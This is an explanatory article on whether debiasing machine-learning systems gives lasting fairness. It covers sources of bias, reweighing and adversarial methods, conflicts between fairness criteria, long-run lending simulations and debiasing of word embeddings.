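# Whether debiasing machine-learning systems produces lasting fairness

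## What debiasing does and what lasting fairness would require

Debiasing, also called bias mitigation, is the practice of changing a machine-learning system so that it treats social groups more equally. The system learns a rule from past examples, such as earlier loan applicants and whether they repaid, and applies it to new cases. If the rule approves men more often than women, or misses an illness more often in one ethnic group than in another, developers can alter the examples, the training procedure or the system's outputs until the measured gap shrinks. They usually compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or nationality on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect.

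Research on the subject grew sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's maker disputed the finding. Computer scientists have since devised many corrections. Critics argue that many of these only hide the disparity, or that no technical correction can secure fairness. Whether a correction works depends largely on what caused the disparity.

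### Where disparities come from

Developers often blame "biased data" for unfair models. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argued that the phrase covers too many separate problems to guide a remedy. They illustrated this with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's because it was trained on too few women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague builds a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates, and it seldom picks women. He also collects more examples of women, but this doesn't help because the new examples carry the same unfair ratings as the old ones.

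Historical inequality can produce a disparity even when the data are accurate. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched reality. Whether it should match reality is a value judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable depending on a sensitive characteristic when in principle it should not, which requires the same judgement.

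Samples can also be unrepresentative. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising categories such as "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan.

Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that favours one group. A developer who wants to predict crime usually has only arrest records, and police do not patrol all neighbourhoods equally. Medical records likewise contain too few diagnoses for patients who have trouble reaching a doctor. This error is hard to notice because developers normally train and test a model on labels from the same source, so a model that reproduces the error looks accurate. Other disparities enter later, for instance when developers fit a single model to groups that differ,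 or when users apply its output to a purpose nobody planned for.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested which causes of bias matter most. In seven datasets, they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, switched some of that group's positive labels to negative, and strengthened or weakened the features that reveal group membership. They then evaluated the models on unaltered test data. Removing people did less harm than the literature usually assumes, while false labels combined with revealing features could do far more. The test is limited because policing may already have skewed some of the test labels, such as recorded reoffending. Still, the result suggests that adding more data, the remedy for the smile detector, will often miss the main problem.

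### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode may for race or a first name for sex. Proxies are why the simplest remedy, deleting the protected attribute from the data, often fails. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attributed this failure to "redundant encodings", meaning that a model can still predict the deleted attribute from the remaining features, alone or together.

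Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured the effect of deleting the protected attribute. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions, with and without the attribute, and compared how often each group received the favourable prediction. On US census data, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000 a year, the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex in the data and 16.65 without it. On German credit records the gap fell only from 11.09 to 9.32 points, and on data about crime in US communities from 40.14 to 38.07. On the 2001 Dutch census, however, the gap in predictions of who held a high-level occupation fell by about half, from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

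Deleting a feature sometimes helps a good deal, presumably when few other features carry the same information. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a study using synthetic loan data, deletion worked better than explicit fairness corrections, though the researchers warned that real lending records may contain stronger proxies.

Removing a model's dependence on a protected attribute sometimes requires keeping that attribute as an input. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, generated data with a group marker and a measurement that tended to be higher in one group. A model trained without debiasing gave both a positive weight. Deleting the marker would have left the group difference in the measurement. The debiased model kept the marker and gave it a negative weight, which cancelled the part of the measurement that came from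 group membership.

### Three places to intervene

To debias a system, developers can change the data before training, the learning procedure during training, or the outputs after training. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon distribute toolkits of debiasing methods, as Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues note in *Debiasing classifiers* (2020).

Reweighing is a method for the data. Kamiran and Calders set it out in detail, and the city of Amsterdam later used it on a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Each person in the training data receives a weight, which determines how much that person counts when the model learns:

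weight = P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose group A has 50 people, 30 of them with a positive label, and group B has 50 people, 10 of them with a positive label. Overall, 40% of the labels are positive, half the people are in group A, and 30% are in group A with a positive label. Each person in that 30% therefore gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

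| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| A, negative | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, positive | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B, negative | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

The positive rate was 60% in A and 20% in B. Weighting the data made it 40% in both without changing anyone's label.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows how reweighing changes the predictions of an ideal logistic regression, a standard model that outputs probabilities, when group membership is among its inputs. Reweighing shifts each group's predictions towards the overall average. With the numbers above, it multiplies the predicted odds of a positive outcome by 0.44 for everyone in A and by 2.67 for everyone in B. A person whom the original model rated at 50% would end up at about 31% if they were in A and 73% if they were in B.

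Whether the downward shift harms the group depends on the accuracy of the labels. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets with accurate labels, in which 13.5% of a minority had a condition against 10% of the majority. Reweighing raised the share of the minority's true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. These extra missed cases accounted for roughly three-quarters of the narrowing between the groups. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the gap and the accuracy would have seen an improvement with no drawback. But if the labels undercount a group's cases, as can happen when clinics screen some ethnic minorities less often for postpartum depression, the group's recorded rate is too low, and reweighing may push its predictions closer to the truth.

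A developer can intervene during training by having the model minimise its prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with a second model, called an adversary, which is trained to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions. Each training step adjusts the first model to predict the outcome better and to make the adversary's guesses worse. Once the adversary can do no better than it would without the predictions, they carry no information about the group. In a variant, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the predictions help it only if they differ between groups among people with the same outcome. Zhang and colleagues proved that the method reaches its goal under certain conditions, but acknowledged that most neural networks do not meet them. They also found that poorly chosen settings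 quickly made the training fail.

Developers can leave a trained model unchanged and adjust how its scores are turned into decisions. A lender normally approves everyone above a single cutoff. Hardt and colleagues proposed a separate cutoff for each group, chosen so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. They tested this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cutoff. Separate cutoffs removed that difference, and the lender kept 92.8% of the greatest possible profit, compared with 99.3% under the single cutoff. The method requires the lender to use each applicant's group when deciding. Kamiran and Calders avoided this because it can amount to reverse discrimination and expose the decision maker to legal claims.

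### What counts as equal treatment

Which gap a method closes depends on how its designer defines fairness. The main definitions can all be tested with the counts that Zhang and colleagues published for a model predicting who earned over $50,000, before and after they corrected it with an adversary. A true positive is a high earner the model classed correctly, and a false negative is a high earner it classed as a low earner. A false positive is a low earner it classed as a high earner, and a true negative is a low earner it classed correctly. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

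| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 325 | 2,062 | 327 | 1,840 |
| False negatives | 265 | 1,194 | 263 | 1,416 |
| False positives | 120 | 697 | 313 | 533 |
| True negatives | 4,711 | 6,907 | 4,518 | 7,071 |
| Predicted positive | 8.2% | 25.4% | 11.8% | 21.9% |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 63.3% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
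| Positive predictions that are correct | 73.0% | 74.7% | 51.1% | 77.5% |

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the positive decision at the same rate. For women before the correction that rate is (325 + 120) / 5,421, or 8.2%, and the model fails the criterion both before and after. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity on two grounds. It permits a firm to choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfectly accurate model wherever the groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question. (Here the base rate is 11% for women and 30% for men.)

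They proposed equalized odds instead, which requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. The true positive rate is the share of actual high earners the model identifies, which was 325 out of 590 for women before the correction. The false positive rate is the share of actual low earners it wrongly classifies as high earners. The corrected model comes close to equality on both. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, which the separate credit cutoffs achieved. Stricter criteria cost the lender more in that study. Equalized odds left 80.2% of the greatest possible profit, and demographic parity left 69.8%.

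Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction be correct equally often in each group. The uncorrected model nearly satisfies it, with positive predictions correct 73.0% of the time in one group and 74.7% in the other. The corrected model does not, because almost half of the women it classifies as high earners are not high earners. When base rates differ this much, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

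The gap closed mainly because the model found 222 fewer high-earning men after the correction. It found only 2 more high-earning women. This is very nearly levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

### Four tests of a lasting correction

A correction may close a gap on the data and measure it was designed for but achieve little beyond them. To count as lasting, it should also hold under another measure of bias, on new data or with corrected labels, in a later use of the model, and over time.

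In the census model, the difference in true positive rates shrank from about 8 points to 1, but the difference in how often positive predictions were correct grew from under 2 points to 26. Since the fairness criteria conflict, no correction can satisfy all of them, and failure on one is not by itself a sign that the correction is fake. Failure on a second measure counts heavily when that measure concerns the same complaint as the first, or when it captures a loss that the affected people would care about and the designer did not report.

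A more basic problem is that a debiased model may not stay fair on new data. Agrawal and colleagues applied three debiasing methods to nine prediction tasks and repeated each experiment with 100 different splits of the data into training and test sets. In four of the tasks, no method achieved the intended equality outside the training data, and some corrected models were less fair than the originals. They argue that this happens because a fairness constraint makes a model more sensitive to the particular sample it was trained on. Using a model in a different place can have a similar effect, since data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis.

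Judging a debiased model against corrected labels can make it look better or worse. Kamiran and Calders reported that one of their methods, which is related to reweighing and duplicates or drops borderline cases, cut the gap in the census predictions from 16.48 to 3.32 points while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%. They measured accuracy against the original labels because, they argued, any guess about which labels were wrong would favour some methods over others. Where the original labels record past discrimination, some of the measured loss in accuracy may come from the model no longer reproducing that discrimination.

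People other than a model's designers may also use it. Suresh and Guttag observed that judges may interpret a risk score in ways its designers did not account for. The problem is greater for components that developers reuse, such as word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language applications. A developer who removes a gender association from an embedding does not know every program in which others will use it.

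The population changes over time, and the model's decisions also change the world from which developers collect the next round of data. These effects need not be harmful. Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the firm, which then has a reason to gather better information about that group. If they are right, this kind of correction could become more effective over time.

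### Two charges of superficiality

People who call debiasing superficial may mean that the method has moved the disparity to where the chosen measure does not detect it, and that a different measure or a later use will reveal it. This is a factual claim, and the four tests provide direct evidence about it. Zhang and colleagues conceded part of it in a footnote, saying that "debias" may be the wrong word because some bias can remain.

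Others mean that the disparity was the wrong target. A hiring model could select men and women at equal rates for decades and still judge both by a quality that has nothing to do with the job. Making the equal rates last would not answer this objection, and neither would a better statistic of the same type. Hardt and colleagues showed why with two imaginary lenders. One lender's score draws on something like the language applicants speak at home, which tracks their ethnic group but does not otherwise help predict repayment. The other's draws on wealth, which directly affects repayment and is unequally distributed. Only the first clearly looks like profiling. Yet they constructed the two cases so that groups, outcomes and scores have exactly the same statistical relationship in both, so any test that uses only those quantities must give the same result for both lenders. For this reason they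 declined to treat their own criterion as "proof of fairness". To tell the lenders apart, someone has to find out what the features mean and decide which of them a lender may use.

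## Mathematical limits of fairness constraints and models of their long-run effects

Zhang and colleagues' income model lost predictive parity when they brought it close to equalized odds. When groups have different base rates, the arithmetic relating these two criteria allows a model to meet both only if its predictions are nearly perfect. Chouldechova (2017) derived this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* while studying the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had found unequal false positive rates, and Northpointe, which made COMPAS, responded that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct.

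### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a tool flags some people as likely to reoffend, in a group where the base rate of reoffending is p. The tool's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags, its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses, and its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal across groups.

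In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups, its false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. For example, if the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, the false positive rates are about 0.47 and 0.20.

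| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of all flags) | 233 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A developer can lower group A's false positive rate to 20%, but only by creating a gap between the groups on another measure. If 60% of the flags in group A must still be correct, the tool can find only 30% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 70% in group B. If the tool still finds 70% of group A's reoffenders, 78% of its flags will be correct in group A, compared with 60% in group B.

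In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the difference. Critics of ProPublica said it had set the cutoff for "high-risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found unequal error rates at the higher cutoff they preferred.

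How much this matters depends on how the rating is used. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average 3.2 months more than their counterparts in group B. Some US agencies instead use such ratings to decide who gets support, in which case a false positive may be closer to a benefit.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tools that output probabilities. They considered three conditions:

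- Calibration within groups: of the people who receive a score of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and the same holds for every other score and in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when x = 1 and y =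 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool cannot even come close to meeting all three conditions unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so a panel of judges who estimated risks by hand would face the same conflict.

Debiasing can still narrow the gaps if it improves prediction. If the tool in the example found 90% of reoffenders and 90% of its flags were correct, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%. Some criteria can also be met together. The tool in the table satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity, because it has the same true positive rate in both groups and its flags are correct equally often. But no developer can close every gap while base rates differ, so a claim to have removed "bias" means little unless the developer names the criterion.

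### When a constraint corrects biased labels

The conflict theorems concern recorded outcomes, whose base rates may differ between groups even when the true rates do not. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) mention crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. They proved that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate in such cases.

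Suppose a company learns whom to hire from its records. In each of two groups, 60 of every 90 applicants whom the best possible rule would accept would do well, and 30 would do badly. But biased assessors recorded half of the successful people in the disadvantaged group as failures, so that group's records show 30 successes and 60 failures. A learning procedure that minimises recorded errors will reject the whole group, because accepting these applicants would produce 60 apparent mistakes in every 90 cases, while rejecting them produces 30.

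Equal opportunity prevents this shortcut. It requires equal true positive rates, so a model that rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group must also reject everyone in the other group. The other group's records are sound, and rejecting everyone in it adds 30 mistakes in every 90 cases. As long as the disadvantaged group is the smaller one, the shortcut adds more mistakes than it removes, and the procedure returns to the best rule. That rule also passes the fairness test on the biased records. The assessors mislabelled successful people at random, so the rule accepts the same share of those they labelled correctly as of all successful people.

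In general, let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η the error rate of the best possible rule, and ν the share of that group's positive cases recorded as negative. When mislabelling is the only bias, the constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the hiring example, η is 1/3 and ν is 1/2, and the condition holds whenever r is below 1/2. Blum and Stangl also allowed for examples missing from the data. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most 1/3 of the population and the best rule has an error rate below 1/4, the constraint works no matter how severe the bias is, unless the bias erases every positive example or every negative one.

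The proof depends on strong assumptions. The two groups must have equal true base rates, and the best rule must be equally accurate for both, with errors that fall at random. The advantaged group's data must be unbiased, and the bias in the other group's data must affect positive cases at random. The developer must also have unlimited data.

Closely related corrections can fail under the same assumptions. Equalized odds cannot repair mislabelling, because when the best rule accepts successful people who were recorded as failures, they count as false positives and the rule appears to violate the criterion. Demographic parity fails when positive examples are missing. If half of each group is qualified but half of the qualified people in one group never entered the records, the best rule accepts 50% of one group's records and 33% of the other's, so the constraint rules it out. Weighting the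 disadvantaged group's positive examples until the groups' positive rates match works for missing positives or mislabelling alone, but can fail when a dataset has both missing and mislabelled examples. Missing negatives can offset mislabelled positives, so the overall rate looks correct and the weights change nothing.

In a 2019 experiment described in *How to be fair?* (2024), Wick, Panda and Tristan added increasing amounts of bias to a fair dataset, trained models on the biased data and scored them against the fair data. Measured this way, fairer models were also more accurate. But when the bias came from sampling people unevenly, every fairness method failed except one that also learned from unlabelled examples.

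In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma (2023) extended the proof to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and, in a technical sense, robust. A developer who has only the biased records cannot check whether these conditions hold, and a wrong guess can cause harm, as it did when Ionescu and colleagues reweighed accurate labels.

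### What a loan does to the borrower

A fairness constraint that works on today's population may still change that population for the worse. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied this with a model of lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). A bank sees each applicant's credit score, which indicates the chance of repayment, and lends to everyone above a cutoff. Repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and rejection leaves the applicant's score unchanged.

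For someone who repays with probability q, the expected change is 75q − 150(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above two-thirds. A default costs the bank the sum it lent, while a repayment earns it only interest. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only when q is above 80%. A bank interested only in profit therefore turns away people whose q is between two-thirds and 80%, even though they would gain from a loan on average.

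Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, twenty have a 75% chance, twenty have a 55% chance, and forty have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the members most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Chance of repayment among the last 20 accepted | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (bank seeks profit only) | 90% | +10.5 |
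| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 60% | 55% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 40% | −3.0 |

Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group, and it picks the share that earns it the most overall. If that share is 40%, the disadvantaged group's average score rises more than it would without this constraint. At 60% the score rises less than it would without the constraint, and at 80% it falls. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank's profit then depends mainly on the majority, and the share it picks will be close to the most profitable one for the majority.

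Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and neither is safer in general. When scores within the disadvantaged group are very unequal, equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend to fewer people in that group than it would without any constraint. In this model, a bank that seeks only profit never lowers the group's average score, as long as the bank needs better odds of repayment to expect a profit than a borrower needs to expect a score increase.

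"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applies its lending model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as seeking profit alone. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the average. A bank facing losses that large rejects many people who would have benefited from a loan, so a fairness rule can help by getting more of them approved.

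A fairness constraint that increases lending to a group is also more likely to help if the bank's scores underestimate how often that group repays, because the bank would otherwise lend to it too little. Liu and colleagues suggested dropping parity and choosing the cutoff that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting the bank's lost profit. Both this approach and any claim that parity will help borrowers require a reliable estimate of how loans affect them.

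### When lenders and borrowers both gain

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used similar dynamics to ask when a fairer policy also ends up better for the lender. They gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's choice of cutoffs, then judged each choice on the population it produced. A weight that looks like a reasonable compromise on the original data can turn out to be a mistake, because a higher weight would have improved either fairness or the lender's outcome without worsening the other.

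This happens when lending to a borrower at the lender's break-even point leads, on average, to lower future costs for the lender than rejecting them. Lending to people just below that point costs little now, and those who repay return as better customers. In a simulation with 500,000 applicants drawn from the 2003 credit data, every weight below about 0.19 was a mistake of this kind. At that weight, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. When a repayment raised scores by 150 points instead of 75, the 0.19 limit rose to 0.27.

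The gain depended on the definition of fairness. These simulations measured it by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, which a lender can lower only by accepting more people from that group. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead measured the difference between the groups, the lender could also reduce it by turning away white applicants, whose cutoff rose from about 600 to 700. The lender lost more from this levelling down than it gained from Black applicants.

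A policy can also look better over time because people are doing worse. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them. Giving more weight to fairness led to more loans for Black applicants, more defaults and lower chances of repayment. Yet measured accuracy improved because more of the people the model rejected would have defaulted, so a developer who tracked only accuracy and rejection rates would have judged the policy a success.

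### What happens when decisions repeat

Liu and colleagues modelled one round of lending. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulations by D'Amour and colleagues in 2020 showed that such one-step results do not reliably predict outcomes over many rounds, even with a fixed pool of applicants. In those simulations, a lender that followed an equal opportunity constraint harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while one that sought only profit did not.

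Palit and colleagues built a simulator in which loan applicants also react to lending decisions. Its 12,000 men and 12,000 women are based on US census data, and the men start out wealthier. People who repay a loan become richer, and people apply more often when their group is wealthy and has recently received loans. The lender learns by trial and error over 3,000 episodes of 200 steps each.

With no fairness requirement, the final gap in average wealth was 1,181 in the simulator's units. A penalty on unequal true positive rates reduced it only to 1,087. The lender met this requirement early, and then the penalty faded and the lender pursued only profit. It treated creditworthy applicants equally, but men applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person. As fewer and fewer women applied, the share of women who received a loan in a given episode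 fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8%.

A penalty on the wealth gap itself reduced the gap to 46.5, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. This penalty could not fade in the same way, because differences in application rates kept widening the gap. The result also depended on a learning method that accounts for how applicants respond. A more conventional method with the same penalty overcorrected, so that women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's and the gap averaged 745. The simulator also favors generous lending, because a default does not reduce the borrower's wealth. It therefore cannot reproduce the harm that Liu and colleagues found, in which loans lower people's scores.

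Feedback can also hide a disparity from the lender. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to that person, so if it rejects everyone in a group, it never gets evidence that those rejections were wrong. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender whose first training data contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of the population. Although the lender retrained its model repeatedly, it never approved anyone from that group.

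The lender would not have seen the problem in its own figures. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.81 on the data the lender had collected, while a model that started from representative data scored 0.80. On the whole population, the scores were 0.66 and 0.76. A single temporary rise in the cutoff could shut a group out in the same way. Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalized odds would push firms to gather better information about badly predicted groups, but a firm that never accepts anyone from a group cannot gather this information from its own loans.

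Chien and colleagues tested two remedies. The lender can tell rejected applicants what they would have to change to be approved, or it can approve some people at random. Both supply the missing evidence, but applicants may make changes that get them approved without making them more likely to repay, and people approved at random may end up with debts they cannot pay.

Crime records can mislead predictive policing models. Police who patrol a neighbourhood more heavily record more crime there, and a model trained on those records sends them back. The speed of this effect depends on the algorithm. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several algorithms in simulated patrols of Baltimore. In 75% of scenarios, the algorithm based on the long-term density of recorded crime produced the slowest change in how equally police were spread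 across neighbourhoods.

Making every decision fair may not prevent lasting inequality. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes a model in which every decision is fair, efficient and based on merit, but chance and the influence of people's networks still produce long-term unfairness.

In other models, a limited intervention produces lasting equality. Liu and colleagues describe one by Hu and Chen (2018), in which employers follow demographic parity only when filling temporary jobs. Hu and Chen proved that this can lead to an equitable long-term balance in the market for permanent jobs, where no such rule applies. Economists have made similar arguments for affirmative action. Fairness criteria conflict when groups have unequal base rates, so long-run change could also weaken that conflict. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun that the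 effects of decisions on a population can make otherwise incompatible criteria compatible.

### How far real populations have tested the models

Almost all of this evidence comes from proofs and simulations. The credit and census data supply realistic starting populations, but researchers chose the rules for how those populations change. Palit and colleagues explain why better tests are rare. Ordinary credit datasets record one moment under one lending policy, so they cannot show how people would have responded to a different one. A live experiment on long-term harm would require lenders to use policies they expected to fail, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending law.

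*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method meant to rely less on an assumed model. Users can set a limit on the probability that the method returns a model with an unfair long-term effect, but it requires data on how earlier decisions affected people later. Long-term effects also depend on events outside the system. Liu and colleagues stopped at one round partly because changes in the economy might outweigh the effects of lending decisions over longer periods. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that developers must continually maintain fairness where applicants change over time.

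Small changes to the assumptions can reverse a result. Liu and colleagues assumed that a repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. If a default lowered it by only 75, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone more likely than not to repay. Lending to 80 of the 100 people in the example would then raise the group's average score by 18 points instead of lowering it by 3.

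## Experiments on debiased word embeddings

Researchers can test the debiasing of word embeddings directly, by altering the vectors and then searching them for traces of the bias they tried to remove. The best-known evidence that debiasing is superficial comes from a 2019 study that did this for two methods of removing gender stereotypes.

### How an embedding picks up gender

To build an embedding, a program processes a large body of text and gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied this arithmetic to word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and one of the results was the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer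 Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

Word vectors can contain a stereotype that the text never states. "Male nurse" is several times more common in print than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female", because it reflects everything that appears around the word. Stereotypes can also link two ungendered words. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) gives the example of "handsome" and "engineer". If a body of text uses both words mostly for men, they will occur together more often than "sentimental" and "engineer" do, even in sentences without "he" or "she".

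Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished direct bias, an association between a neutral word and a gendered one, from indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. In their embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender.

They measured direct bias with a gender direction, which is roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". A word's bias is its projection on that direction, meaning how far its vector points along it:

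bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. A positive result means the word leans towards "he", and a negative one towards "she". To depend less on a single pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten, including "woman"/"man" and "daughter"/"son", and used the main direction in which the pairs differ. Across 327 occupations, the average size of the projection was 0.08, where 1 would mean that a word's vector lay entirely along the gender direction. The projections correlated moderately (0.51) with US crowd-workers' ratings of which jobs are stereotyped.

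### Two ways to take it out

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed Hard-Debiased, which sets the projection of every neutral word onto the gender direction to zero. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. The first runs along the gender direction, with "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (−1, 0). The second separates caring work from work with machines.

| Word | Before | Gender coordinate set to zero | Rescaled to length 1 |
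|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.28, 0.96) | (0, 0.96) | (0, 1) |
| nanny | (−0.60, 0.80) | (0, 0.80) | (0, 1) |
| mechanic | (0.28, −0.96) | (0, −0.96) | (0, −1) |
| engineer | (0.60, −0.80) | (0, −0.80) | (0, −1) |

Before the correction "nurse" has a similarity of 0.28 to "she" and −0.28 to "he". Afterwards both are 0, and the same holds for the other three jobs. But the two jobs stereotyped as female are still together at one end of the second coordinate, and the two stereotyped as male are at the other. Someone who knew nothing about the gender direction could still sort the four words correctly. (In a real embedding hundreds of other coordinates keep "nurse" and "nanny" from merging.)

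The method preserves the gender of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". A further step adjusts chosen pairs so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd-workers judge 150 analogies that the embedding generated for "she" and "he". A majority saw a stereotype in 19% of them before the correction and 6% after. The female counterpart of a male doctor changed from "nurse" to "physician", while appropriate pairs such as ovarian and prostate cancer remained. Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

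Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to separate gender from the rest of a word's meaning during training. Their method, GN-GloVe, modifies GloVe, a common technique that fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. It minimises a sum of three terms:

total = J<sub>G</sub> + 0.8 J<sub>D</sub> + 0.8 J<sub>E</sub>

J<sub>G</sub> is GloVe's ordinary error. J<sub>D</sub> falls as words that are male by definition, such as "waiter", move away from words that are female by definition, such as "waitress", on one reserved coordinate. J<sub>E</sub> grows when the remaining coordinates of a neutral word point along the gender direction. A developer can delete the reserved coordinate, or keep it for uses where gender matters, such as medicine.

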